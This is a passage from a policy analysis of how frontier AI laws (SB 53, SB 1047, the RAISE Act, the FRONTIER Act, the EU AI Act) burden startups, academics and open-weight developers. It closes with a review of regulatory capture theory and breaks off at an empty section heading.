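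Many firms also disobeyed the law or complied late. In one survey, a majority said they weren't yet compliant when enforcement began. In May 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology companies they shared data with, but the number returned to its old level within a few months. Not every study finds that small firms suffered most. In a survey of German firms by Blind and colleagues, 35 percent reported that data protection rules hampered their innovation and 4.7 percent that the rules helped. Larger firms seemed more likely to report either effect.

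These studies mostly measure costs. Johnson suggests that the literature may have neglected the law's intended benefits, partly because privacy is hard to measure. One study did find that European firms stored 26 percent less data in Microsoft's cloud, relative to American firms, in the law's second year. Another, a survey of Polish students, estimated that they would pay €6.50 a month for four of the new rights. Waldfogel regards the loss of apps as a real cost that supporters of the law should weigh against its benefits, but he doesn't conclude that the law is bad.

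### What carries over to frontier AI

The GDPR applied to nearly every business that handled Europeans' data, including developers working alone. Frontier AI laws apply to perhaps one or two dozen companies, all of which have spent heavily on computing. Some developers would have given up an app over a $10,000 bill, but no firm that trains models with 10^26 operations would give one up for that amount. Training such a model on ten thousand fast chips would take nearly four months even if they always ran at full speed, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $56 million. That figure excludes research, salaries and failed experiments.

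The Commerce Department made this point when it proposed the reporting duty on which the 1,140-hour estimate is based. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), companies planning a training run above 10^26 operations, or acquiring a very large computing cluster, would have to notify the government every quarter. Officials would then send questions about the model's security, safety tests and ownership, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all "well-resourced technology companies", and to take 5,000 hours a year in total. It concluded that small businesses would face no significant burden. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order behind it.

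The 5,000 hours would have come to about 333 per company if the rule covered 15 companies, the maximum the department gave, or 1,000 per company if it covered only five. The US Chamber of Commerce, the lobby group TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association objected that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, told a trade publication that companies might have to pay between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Critics who would benefit from lighter rules have a reason to give high figures, but large technology companies also know better than officials how long such reports take.

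Rinehart also checked the official figure by asking three language models to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. A later article, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), applied a similar method to the original version of the RAISE Act, which required outside audits and five years of record-keeping. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The table prices all the hours at $100.61. For a small frontier developer, the most realistic figure is the share of a $100 million budget. The $3 million column shows what the same duty would cost a firm that none of these rules covers.

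| Estimate | Hours per company | Yearly cost | Share of $3 million | Share of $100 million | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, official figure for 15 companies | 333 | $34,000 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| Commerce rule, Claude | 1,140 | $115,000 | 3.8% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| Original RAISE Act, lowest first-year estimate | 1,070 | $108,000 | 3.6% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| Original RAISE Act, highest first-year estimate | 2,810 | $283,000 | 9.4% | 0.28% | 0.03% |
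| Commerce rule, Wan's upper figure | Not given | $815,500 | 27% | 0.8% | 0.08% |

The language models' estimates are very weak evidence. None of the models had records of what compliance with these rules costs, because nobody had yet complied with them. Their answers for the same rule differ by a factor of four, and differently worded prompts might have produced different numbers. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" but thinks they suggest that officials are too optimistic. The estimates for the Commerce rule barely support that view, since one is below the official figure, one is only 14 percent above it, and only the third is much higher. The official figures are also somewhat doubtful. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal estimates of paperwork burdens and found errors in both directions, including one burden understated by as much as $270 million and another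 overstated by more than 12 million hours.

The conclusion about covered developers holds even if the estimates of hours are far too low. If the true cost were ten times the highest RAISE Act estimate, it would be $2.8 million, or 2.8 percent of a $100 million budget. A company would notice that expense but would be unlikely to abandon a frontier model because of it.

A delay could cost a startup far more than the paperwork. A startup that spends $1.5 billion over three years spends about $42 million a month, so a rule that delayed its main product by a month could cost it more than a century of reporting at the cost Claude estimated. The laws in California and New York don't require developers to get government approval before releasing a model. A licensing system that made developers wait would therefore make the burden argument much stronger, even if it involved fewer forms.

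Actual spending would be better evidence than these estimates, but no developer appears to have published what SB 53 has cost it since January 2026. For Europe, *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the AI Act could make up as much as 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system. That estimate dates from 2021, two years before negotiators agreed to extend the act to general-purpose models, so it can't account for the duties frontier developers now have. The percentage alone also doesn't show whether the act favours large firms, because that depends on how much of the compliance cost is fixed.

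Laws on the use of AI, by contrast, can reach firms of any size. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) examined AB 1018, a California bill on automated systems that make important decisions about people. Its definitions were so broad that a state agency warned they might cover Excel workbooks. Estimates from four language models ranged from $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. These figures are no more reliable than the others, but if they were right, a startup with an annual budget of $3 million would spend between 7 and 20 percent of it on compliance. The privacy evidence is much more relevant to a bill like this than to SB 53.

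### Fifty states, one startup

The venture capital firm a16z argues that startups suffer most when every state writes its own AI law. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and more than 1,500 in the first months of 2026. A large platform can afford lawyers to follow them all, but a startup can't, and it may have customers in every state from its first day online. A state's law can also burden an open-source developer elsewhere who never meant to do business in that state.

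The formula shows when this is a serious problem. Suppose the first state's law costs a firm $100,000 to obey, and each further law costs $20,000 because it differs slightly. Ten such laws cost $280,000, which is 9.3 percent of a $3 million budget. If the other nine states had copied the first law word for word, the cost would have stayed close to $100,000. The burden on a startup therefore depends on the number of differences between the laws that apply to it. The number of bills doesn't measure this, because most bills never pass and many of those that do don't apply to a given company.

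The frontier laws differ less than they might have, especially since New York adopted California's revenue threshold. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's law as another unique state standard because of its shorter deadline for incident reports, but a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet both states' deadlines. The drawback of following the strictest rule everywhere is that one state's legislature then sets the standard for the whole country. This approach also fails if two states make incompatible demands, but so far the frontier laws differ mostly in how much a developer must do and how quickly.

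The frontier laws do not apply to most startups, because most build on other companies' models. Startups are more likely to encounter state laws on hiring, lending, privacy and other uses of AI. A federal override limited to laws on model development, like the one in the House draft of June 2026, would therefore do little for them.

Ramaswamy and Perault's article concerns a constitutional doctrine under which courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. xAI relied partly on this doctrine when it sued over Colorado's AI law in April 2026. Judges have to weigh costs against benefits, but Ramaswamy and Perault concede that judges rarely have systematic data on either. They want legislators to publish an estimate of costs and benefits with every AI bill, review it every six to twelve months once the bill is law,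 and let companies report their costs anonymously to the Commerce Department. These are good ideas whether or not one supports the laws. Until someone carries them out, a16z's claim that the patchwork of state laws disproportionately harms startups is plausible but unmeasured.

Some companies support state laws despite disliking the patchwork they create. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it said it would prefer a federal rule but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". One good federal rule should satisfy a startup that objects only to having fifty rules, so a startup that still objects must be opposed to more than the patchwork. Anthropic's own proposed transparency law would apply only to the largest developers, which it says is meant to spare startups. Anthropic is large enough to comply easily, but the exemption would help small firms regardless of who proposed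 it.

### Duties that customers pass down

An exempt firm can still take on duties through its contracts. A developer that must report incidents within 72 hours may require the startups that use its model to tell it about problems within 24 hours. A bank that buys software from a startup may ask for the safety documents that larger suppliers already publish. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, advises companies that merely partner with covered developers to treat SB 53 as a near-term priority. Law firms benefit from giving this advice, but clients who follow it will incur the cost whether or not the law required it.

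The GDPR offers some evidence that customers' choices can hurt small suppliers. When websites shared data with fewer companies, they tended to keep the larger ones, and two studies found that the market for those services became more concentrated. A buyer that has to vouch for its suppliers may prefer a few well-known ones, even if the small ones are just as careful. Something similar could happen in AI if buyers treat a published safety framework as a mark of quality. But the websites were legally responsible for the data they shared, while a business that buys an AI product has no such responsibility under the frontier laws and so has less reason to drop a small supplier.

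Legislators can stop large developers from passing some of their compliance burden on to startups. Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* describes a clause that voids contracts shifting liability for compliance to others, though the description may predate the 2026 amendment. Such a clause would stop a large developer from making a startup pay its fines, but not from asking the startup to fill in a questionnaire. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. That leaves developers with less legal risk to pass on.

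### Growing into a rule, or being overtaken by one

A threshold can also discourage growth. Trebbi and colleagues cite research, mostly from Europe, which found that firms below an efficient size were unusually common where rules become stricter as firms grow. If crossing a revenue threshold brings duties that cost $2 million a year, and a firm keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it earns, it needs another $10 million of revenue to cover that cost. That is only 2 percent growth for a firm at California's $500 million threshold, but about 60 percent for one at the FRONTIER Act's lower revenue line, which averages about $17 million a year.

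Even so, the lower revenue line would probably discourage few companies from growing, because it applies only to those that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. Investors who put up that much money expect enormous sales and wouldn't give up growth to save $2 million. A law with the same revenue line but no spending test would create a much stronger incentive to stay below the line, because it would affect ordinary software firms with a few dozen employees. By contrast, a developer that stops training just short of a compute threshold risks selling a weaker model than its rivals.

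Some investors may worry more about future thresholds than present ones. A startup that is exempt from the American frontier laws today could lose its exemption if legislators lowered the threshold or extended the duties to smaller models. If an investor thinks there is a one-in-four chance that duties costing $2 million a year will apply, the expected cost is $500,000 a year. Jia and colleagues found that after the GDPR took effect, foreign investment in European technology startups fell by more than local investment, and they thought foreigners' greater uncertainty about the law could explain the difference. AI laws could have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have measured it.

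Thresholds can change in either direction. In California, a state department is to recommend updates to SB 53 every year, according to Skadden, though only the legislature can adopt them. The Commerce Department expected to update the thresholds in its proposal and thought this might limit the number of additional companies covered as AI advanced. To reassure investors, a legislature could promise several years' notice before lowering a threshold, or keep an exemption for small firms regardless of changes to the compute threshold. Either would do little harm while small developers remained far behind the frontier. But if better algorithms let a startup build a dangerous model cheaply, the same promise would delay the rules that legislators most wanted to apply to it.

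## What rules cost academics and open-weight developers

Few academics would have to comply with a frontier law, so they would rarely face the compliance costs that are startups' main worry about regulation. Modifying an existing model with 10^22 operations, for example, would cost a research group about $5,600 at the rental price used above. That is far too little computing to make the group a frontier developer in California or New York. Any harm to academics would come indirectly, from a smaller supply of open-weight models. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings, alter it, and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. If a law makes developers responsible for what other people do with their weights, some developers may stop releasing them.

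Open-weight developers have particular reason to fear such a law. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model, but a developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded.

Suppose a company expects to gain $5 million from releasing a model's weights, through goodwill and other people's improvements, and researchers elsewhere would gain $20 million. If there is a 1 percent chance that someone uses the model to do $1 billion of damage, and the company would have to pay for it, the company's expected cost is $10 million. It will keep the weights private, even though the total benefit of releasing them exceeds the expected harm by $15 million. Without liability, the company would release the model even if the chance of damage were 5 percent, when the expected harm of $50 million would be twice the total benefit.

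### What SB 1047 required

In 2024, Californians argued about the burden SB 1047 would place on academics and open-weight developers. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, according to an unofficial copy of the final text, AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It required developers to assess, before releasing such a model, whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It barred them from releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable.

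The bill would also have required the developer to take reasonable care that derivatives of the model didn't pose such a risk. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies (those trained further on new data). If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a later violation. For a first violation involving $100 million of compute, the limit would be $10 million. The attorney general could also seek damages. Open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility for what users do, but the bill would have voided any contract term that waived liability under it.

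Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model and took on all these duties. People below either threshold had no duties of their own, which protected nearly every academic. But the original developer remained the only party responsible for these smaller modifications, so the rule did not reduce that developer's risk in releasing weights.

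This part of the bill was poorly drafted. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few thousand dollars did not count. This probably would not have helped the original developer much, because the bill also required the developer to test for the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning.

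### The objections and the replies

*California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* (Li, 2024) made the best-known case on behalf of academics. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused a model, although no developer can predict every use. She also thought the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch", would make people afraid to build on models that might disappear. She argued that students and academics, who have much less data and computing power than large companies, would lose the models they study. Li accepted that academic models were then below the bill's threshold, but said this could change if governments invested more in public research.

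Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI and runs an investment fund, argued in TIME that legislators should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. He gave the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Its manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. Ng expected vague requirements to force developers to hire lawyers, which would discourage open releases in particular. Academics would then find it harder to study advanced models and report their flaws, so he thought the bill might make AI less safe. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought Meta itself would be fine but warned that without open models there would be "no academic research on large models" (quoted in The Nation, 2024).

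LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both supported the bill. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) replied to Li that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, an exception legislators had written so that open-source developers could comply. Bengio supported open source but didn't think it was always good. His example was an open model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse images on a large scale. This broke the developer's terms of use, but nobody could take the model back. Bengio wanted a democratic process to decide when such risks outweigh the benefits, rather than leaving that to the most reckless company.

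Hinton called the bill "a very sensible approach" in a statement that Senator Wiener's office published in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. He said little about open models, and his disagreement with LeCun was mainly about how soon AI would become dangerous. According to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, LeCun thought many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI could soon do.

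Ng's analogy works best for harms that a court can address afterwards. A state can prosecute someone who uses a model to write fake product reviews, and the damage from any one case is small. Prosecution protects much less well against mass-casualty attacks, where the attacker may be abroad or dead. The developer may be the last party able to prevent such attacks, which was the bill's reason for regulating development.

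### What the final text had already answered

The bill had addressed the fear of a kill switch before Li's article appeared on 6 August. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) said that open-source developers could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would contain no such switch. The version the committee analysed required a shutdown only of derivatives that the developer controlled, and it counted unmodified copies as derivatives. A cautious reader might still have worried because that version didn't apply the same condition to the original model, but the final text did.

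Wiener amended the bill again on 15 August. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that the amendments set the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which no agency could lower. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases, and removed the penalty of perjury for false compliance statements. A developer would be responsible only for harm that its model caused or materially enabled.

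| Objection | Position in the final text |
|---|---|
| Developers could shut down copies that others had downloaded | Answered: the duty covered only models the developer controlled |
| Academics who modify a large model would become regulated developers | Answered for any modification costing less than $10 million |
| Developers could go to prison over paperwork | Answered: no new criminal liability |
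| Developers would be liable for other people's misuse | Partly answered: only for harm they materially enabled and had not taken reasonable care to prevent |
| Better-funded academic models would be covered | Not answered for private universities |
| The bill regulated a technology instead of its uses | Not answered, because this was the bill's purpose |

Li's concern had less basis for public research than for private universities. The bill applied to companies, individuals and "any other nongovernmental organization", which seems to exclude government laboratories and perhaps public universities. A private university that trained a model costing over $100 million would have had the same duties as a company.

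Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047 from the start, argued in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the bill's main problem for open models remained. Developers still had to take reasonable care over versions of their models that other people made, and nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable. Some precautions might also make a model perform worse, and the bill didn't address how much performance a developer should give up. Developers would have to describe each year how their precautions might fail. Ball thought this would amount to a written admission that open models are less secure, which regulators could later use against them.

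Ball also acknowledged that anyone could remove an open model's safeguards. If a model can help someone cause mass casualties and anyone can remove its safeguards after release, reasonable care may mean not releasing it. Bengio and Ball would probably agree that the bill could have this effect, but Bengio considered it necessary for sufficiently dangerous models, while Ball thought legislators should wait for evidence that such models existed or were close. If they did exist or were close, Ball wrote, something like the amended bill would be among the least burdensome ways to reduce the harm. The June 2026 export controls on two of Anthropic's models suggest that the case for waiting has since weakened.

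In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mentioned neither open models nor any burden on academic research. He complained that the bill covered only the largest models, when "smaller, specialized models" might be just as dangerous. A law that addressed this complaint would cover more academics and open-weight developers than SB 1047 did. Newsom may also have had the objections about open models in mind, since Li, Ng and LeCun had all made them publicly.

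### Who is responsible for a modified model

In July 2025, European regulators set a threshold for when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the documentation duties cover only the changes and the new training data. The threshold comes from guidelines that are not legally binding, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A June 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* used a similar threshold of 25 percent, which legislators later replaced with a fixed amount of compute.

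Someone modifying a model often doesn't know how much compute the original took, because many developers keep the figure secret. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes substitute thresholds for this case, which are a third of 10^25 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. At the rental price used above, reaching the lower threshold of about 3.3 × 10^22 operations would cost less than $20,000. A well-funded university group could therefore become a provider by modifying a mid-sized model whose developer hadn't disclosed its compute and putting the result on the market.

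The FRONTIER Act does not make clear whether modifying an existing model can make someone a frontier developer. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. A frontier developer is an entity that has trained a frontier model using that much computing. On one reading, the original run counts towards the modifier's total. A research group that spent $5,600 fine-tuning a very large open model would then become a frontier developer and face possible penalties of up to $1 million a day. On a narrower reading, only the group's own computing counts, so the group has no duties under the Act. Congress presumably intends the narrower reading, but a short clause would remove the doubt.

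The table shows how the three rules would apply to someone who modifies an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, knows that figure, and releases the modified model.

| Compute used for the modification | SB 1047, final text | EU guidelines | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations (about $5,600) | No duties | Not a provider | Unclear |
| 4 × 10^25 operations (about $22 million) | Developer of a new covered model | Not a provider | Unclear |
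| 1.2 × 10^26 operations (about $67 million) | Developer of a new covered model | Provider | Frontier developer |

Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little training, while a company might spend $22 million teaching a model to read medical scans. The European test is more flexible than it appears in the table. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that regulators judge case by case whether a modification has significantly changed a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They could therefore act on a dangerous modification that used little compute, but everyone else would be somewhat less certain how the rules apply to them.

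The FRONTIER Act also uses "substantial modification" in a second sense that matters more to open-weight developers. The bill defines it as a significant change in a frontier model's deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and gives the release of weights as an example. This definition fits badly with the compute count, because releasing weights involves no training, but it is more useful as a trigger for disclosure. A company that had offered a model only through its own servers would have to reconsider the risks when it decided to give up control of the weights.

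### Exemptions for research and open-source models

One of the two EU AI Act exemptions that could help academics covers research models that are not yet on the market. The Commission treats making a model available for download in the EU as putting it on the market, so a university that publishes weights alongside a paper may lose this exemption.

The EU AI Act exempts providers of qualifying open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators, preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

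Some common ways of sharing models don't meet this standard. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes that a licence limited to research or non-commercial use disqualifies a model. This is awkward for academics, who may choose such a licence to limit misuse. Charging commercial users while letting others use the model for free also disqualifies it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. So does collecting users' personal data, unless this is strictly for security.

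The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers of open models that large have to assess risks and report serious incidents, just as developers of closed ones do, even though they can't see what people do with downloaded copies. They will often learn of an incident only if a user or a journalist tells them.

American law distinguishes less between universities and companies. California, unlike New York, does not exempt universities, and many research universities take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If one of them trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it could meet California's definition of a large frontier developer and need a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would be less likely to put a university in its upper tiers, because those tiers have spending tests. The Act's definitions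 make no exception for open weights, but the cybersecurity part of a developer's framework only has to protect weights that are not public.

### Whether rules have reduced open releases

No study appears to have measured whether SB 53 or the EU AI Act has led developers to withhold weights. The American laws have probably had little effect on this. SB 53 does not create new liability, which was the feature of SB 1047 that most worried open-weight developers. The developer of an open model could still be sued for ordinary negligence, as was true before SB 53.

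Europe is a better place to look for an effect, because its duties on the largest models apply whether or not their weights are open. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them with fines from a year later. Meta, which had released many open-weight models, refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but signing was voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were still releasing open-weight models in 2026, so the rules have evidently not stopped such releases altogether.

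A good study would compare what each developer released in Europe with what it released elsewhere, and check whether models trained with just over 10^25 operations were less likely to have open weights than models trained with just under that number. It would also have to allow for commercial motives. A company that is behind its rivals may give its weights away to attract users and stop once it has something valuable to sell, whatever the law requires.

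### Whether open models near the frontier should be exempt

Chinese open-weight models weaken both sides' arguments. If American developers stopped releasing weights, academics could still study the Chinese models, so the damage to research would be smaller than LeCun predicted. But malicious users could use those models too, so restricting American developers would prevent less harm. A state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States.

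An American developer might therefore argue that its release adds no danger when a similar Chinese model is already available. This argument would have carried little weight under SB 1047. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, unless the other source was a covered model or a derivative of one. The FRONTIER Act similarly excludes publicly accessible information only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. These provisions stop developers from using each other's releases as an excuse, but they can also penalise a company for releasing something that adds almost nothing to what attackers already have.

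However, the availability of one dangerous model isn't a good reason to exempt all later ones. A new model may be better than the Chinese alternatives, easier to modify or cheaper to run. Before release, a developer can test whether it adds to the danger by comparing what people can do with it and with existing models.

There is a good case for sparing small open models from paperwork, as the EU does. Exempting open models near the frontier from safety testing is much harder to justify. The tests cost about the same whether or not a developer plans to publish the weights, and mistakes are harder to correct once the weights are public. On liability, a legislature could require tests before release but protect developers that had done them properly from claims over misuse they couldn't have foreseen. This would remove some of the uncertainty that Ball described, though people harmed by the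 model might then have nobody to sue.

### What rules can give researchers

Legislation can also help academics, who have long lacked computing power. SB 1047 included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Wiener moved the planned cluster to the University of California in the August amendments. The veto ended that plan, but SB 53 revived it, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a press release from Wiener's office.

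Its value will depend on funding. Under SB 1047, even the planning could not have started until the legislature budgeted money for it. Renting enough computing for one training run of 10^26 operations costs about $56 million. The same money could give 1,000 research groups 10^23 operations each, enough for every group to train a model that just meets the EU's usual threshold for general-purpose AI. Dividing the money this way would support many more experiments but wouldn't let any group study how a frontier model develops during training.

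Researchers also need permission to test models that companies keep on their own servers. AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid getting around a model's safeguards, which researchers have to do to study them. A company can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue, so academics can face restrictions even where there is no AI law. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own computers face less risk because they don't need an account that the company could close.

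Li later helped lead the group that wrote the report on frontier AI for Newsom. In it, Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators, which are rules that protect people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. A safe harbour might cover researchers who test a model in good faith, avoid harming users and tell the company about a dangerous flaw before publishing it. To be useful, it would also have to limit account closures, since researchers can't test a model they can't access. Companies could reasonably object that attackers would pose as researchers, but registering evaluators in advance would reduce that risk.

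Wiener's office lists published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections among the main provisions of SB 53, but no safe harbour for outside testers. SB 1047 would have gone slightly further for some academics by extending whistleblower protections to unpaid advisers who helped a developer assess the risk of critical harm. Those protections would not have covered researchers who tested a model without the developer's invitation.

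## Regulatory capture and its record in earlier technology industries

Both arguments about AI regulation include the charge that large companies steer policy in their own interest. Economists and political scientists call this regulatory capture. They have studied it since the 1950s but have not agreed on how common it is.

### What counts as capture

The best-known theory of regulatory capture comes from Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though nearly everyone now associates the article with the idea.

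Stigler lists four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that weaken substitutes for its product, and help in fixing prices. Control over entry is often worth more than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. Stigler's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that licensed airlines. When Stigler wrote, it had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

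Industries can win such favours because the people who bear the cost have little reason to fight. Stigler estimated that America's quotas on imported oil cost $5 billion a year or more. That was about $25 for each American, too little to organise over, while every refiner with a quota had a great deal at stake.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. If interest groups drove the rules, limits should have been looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, because trucks competed less for that freight. The data fitted both predictions. But limits were also looser where roads were better, which is what a legislature worried about road damage would have chosen. Together, the three factors explained half the variation in limits for four-wheel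 trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

The theory also allows for regulation that favours smaller firms. Stigler thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market, and the oil quotas support this. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) gives a broad definition of capture, in which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, and a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The broad definition covers almost all successful lobbying, including lobbying that corrects a legislator's mistake. Dal Bó also found that evidence on the causes and consequences of capture was scarce.

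Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a stricter test for showing capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. An analyst has to state what the public interest requires in terms that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused part of it. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to define the public interest is by the statutes Congress has passed.

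Most accusations of regulatory capture fail because they don't prove intent. Showing that a firm gained from a rule or had a motive to seek it isn't enough, because every rule benefits somebody. Scholars often quote an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the new railway commission because it would come to take the "railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter only records what Olney expected to happen. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest to a proven American case, there is no firm evidence that the airlines caused the policy.

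Historians have also withdrawn some claims of regulatory capture. In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and economists later attributed this to existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter report essentially no evidence for this explanation and note that every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision.

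Capture also comes in degrees. If a rule provides benefits worth 100 to the public and costs 60, the public gains 40. If lobbying reduces the benefits by 15, the public still gains 25, and Carpenter and Moss call the capture weak. If lobbying reduces them by 50, the public is 10 worse off than with no rule, and the capture is strong. They suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture is rare, so finding some industry influence is seldom a good reason to repeal a rule.

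### Two directions of capture

Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add what they call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. They think this kind is now probably more common, because most firms would rather escape environmental and safety rules than use them against competitors. In one of their examples, two federal banking agencies overrode state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s by declaring that the laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

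Some people who make the burden argument suspect entry-barrier capture, in which large firms seek rules that keep smaller competitors out. But a rule can favour large firms even if nobody intended it to. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples: drug approval, which established companies can afford more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many small banks closed. Such effects count against a rule, but they are capture only if the large firms worked to bring them about.

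Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a company that forestalls a law by regulating itself is engaged in corrosive capture if it deliberately secures a worse result for the public, for instance with a pledge it doesn't mean to keep. But in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, a pledge can leave the public at least as well off as a campaign for the law would have, and that isn't capture under the test, whatever the company's motive.

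### Whether new technology raises the risk

Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Regulators who can't follow the technology ask the companies for help. The companies then recommend their own practices as the standard, which rivals with other methods or less money struggle to meet. Dickinson notes that GAO, Congress's audit office, found a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise in 2025. He would prefer courts to apply existing law.

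These conditions give companies an opportunity to capture a regulator, but don't show that they have used it. Stigler's examples were railways, trucking and oil, which were not fast-moving industries, so capture doesn't require rapid change. A regulator's reliance on industry information doesn't prove capture either. Moss and Carpenter describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which a regulator acting for the public still makes decisions that look favourable to industry, because it needs facts that only companies have. Those decisions can be better for the public than a ban or no rule.

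The evidence on how regulatory capture works is mixed. Zheng's *The revolving door* reports that a growing number of studies fail to confirm, or contradict, the common assumption that officials who hope for industry jobs go easy on the industry, perhaps because officials advertise their skill by being tough. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* also treats the effect on regulation as an open question. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined public comments to regulators and found that civil society groups cited evidence of every type at two to three times the rate of businesses. This is some evidence against the theory that industry wins by flooding officials with information, though companies may save their best information for private meetings.

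*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, saying that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades and that large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage instead. Several of the cases below fit that description because the companies mostly wanted fewer rules or more control over how officials applied them.

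### Derivatives dealers

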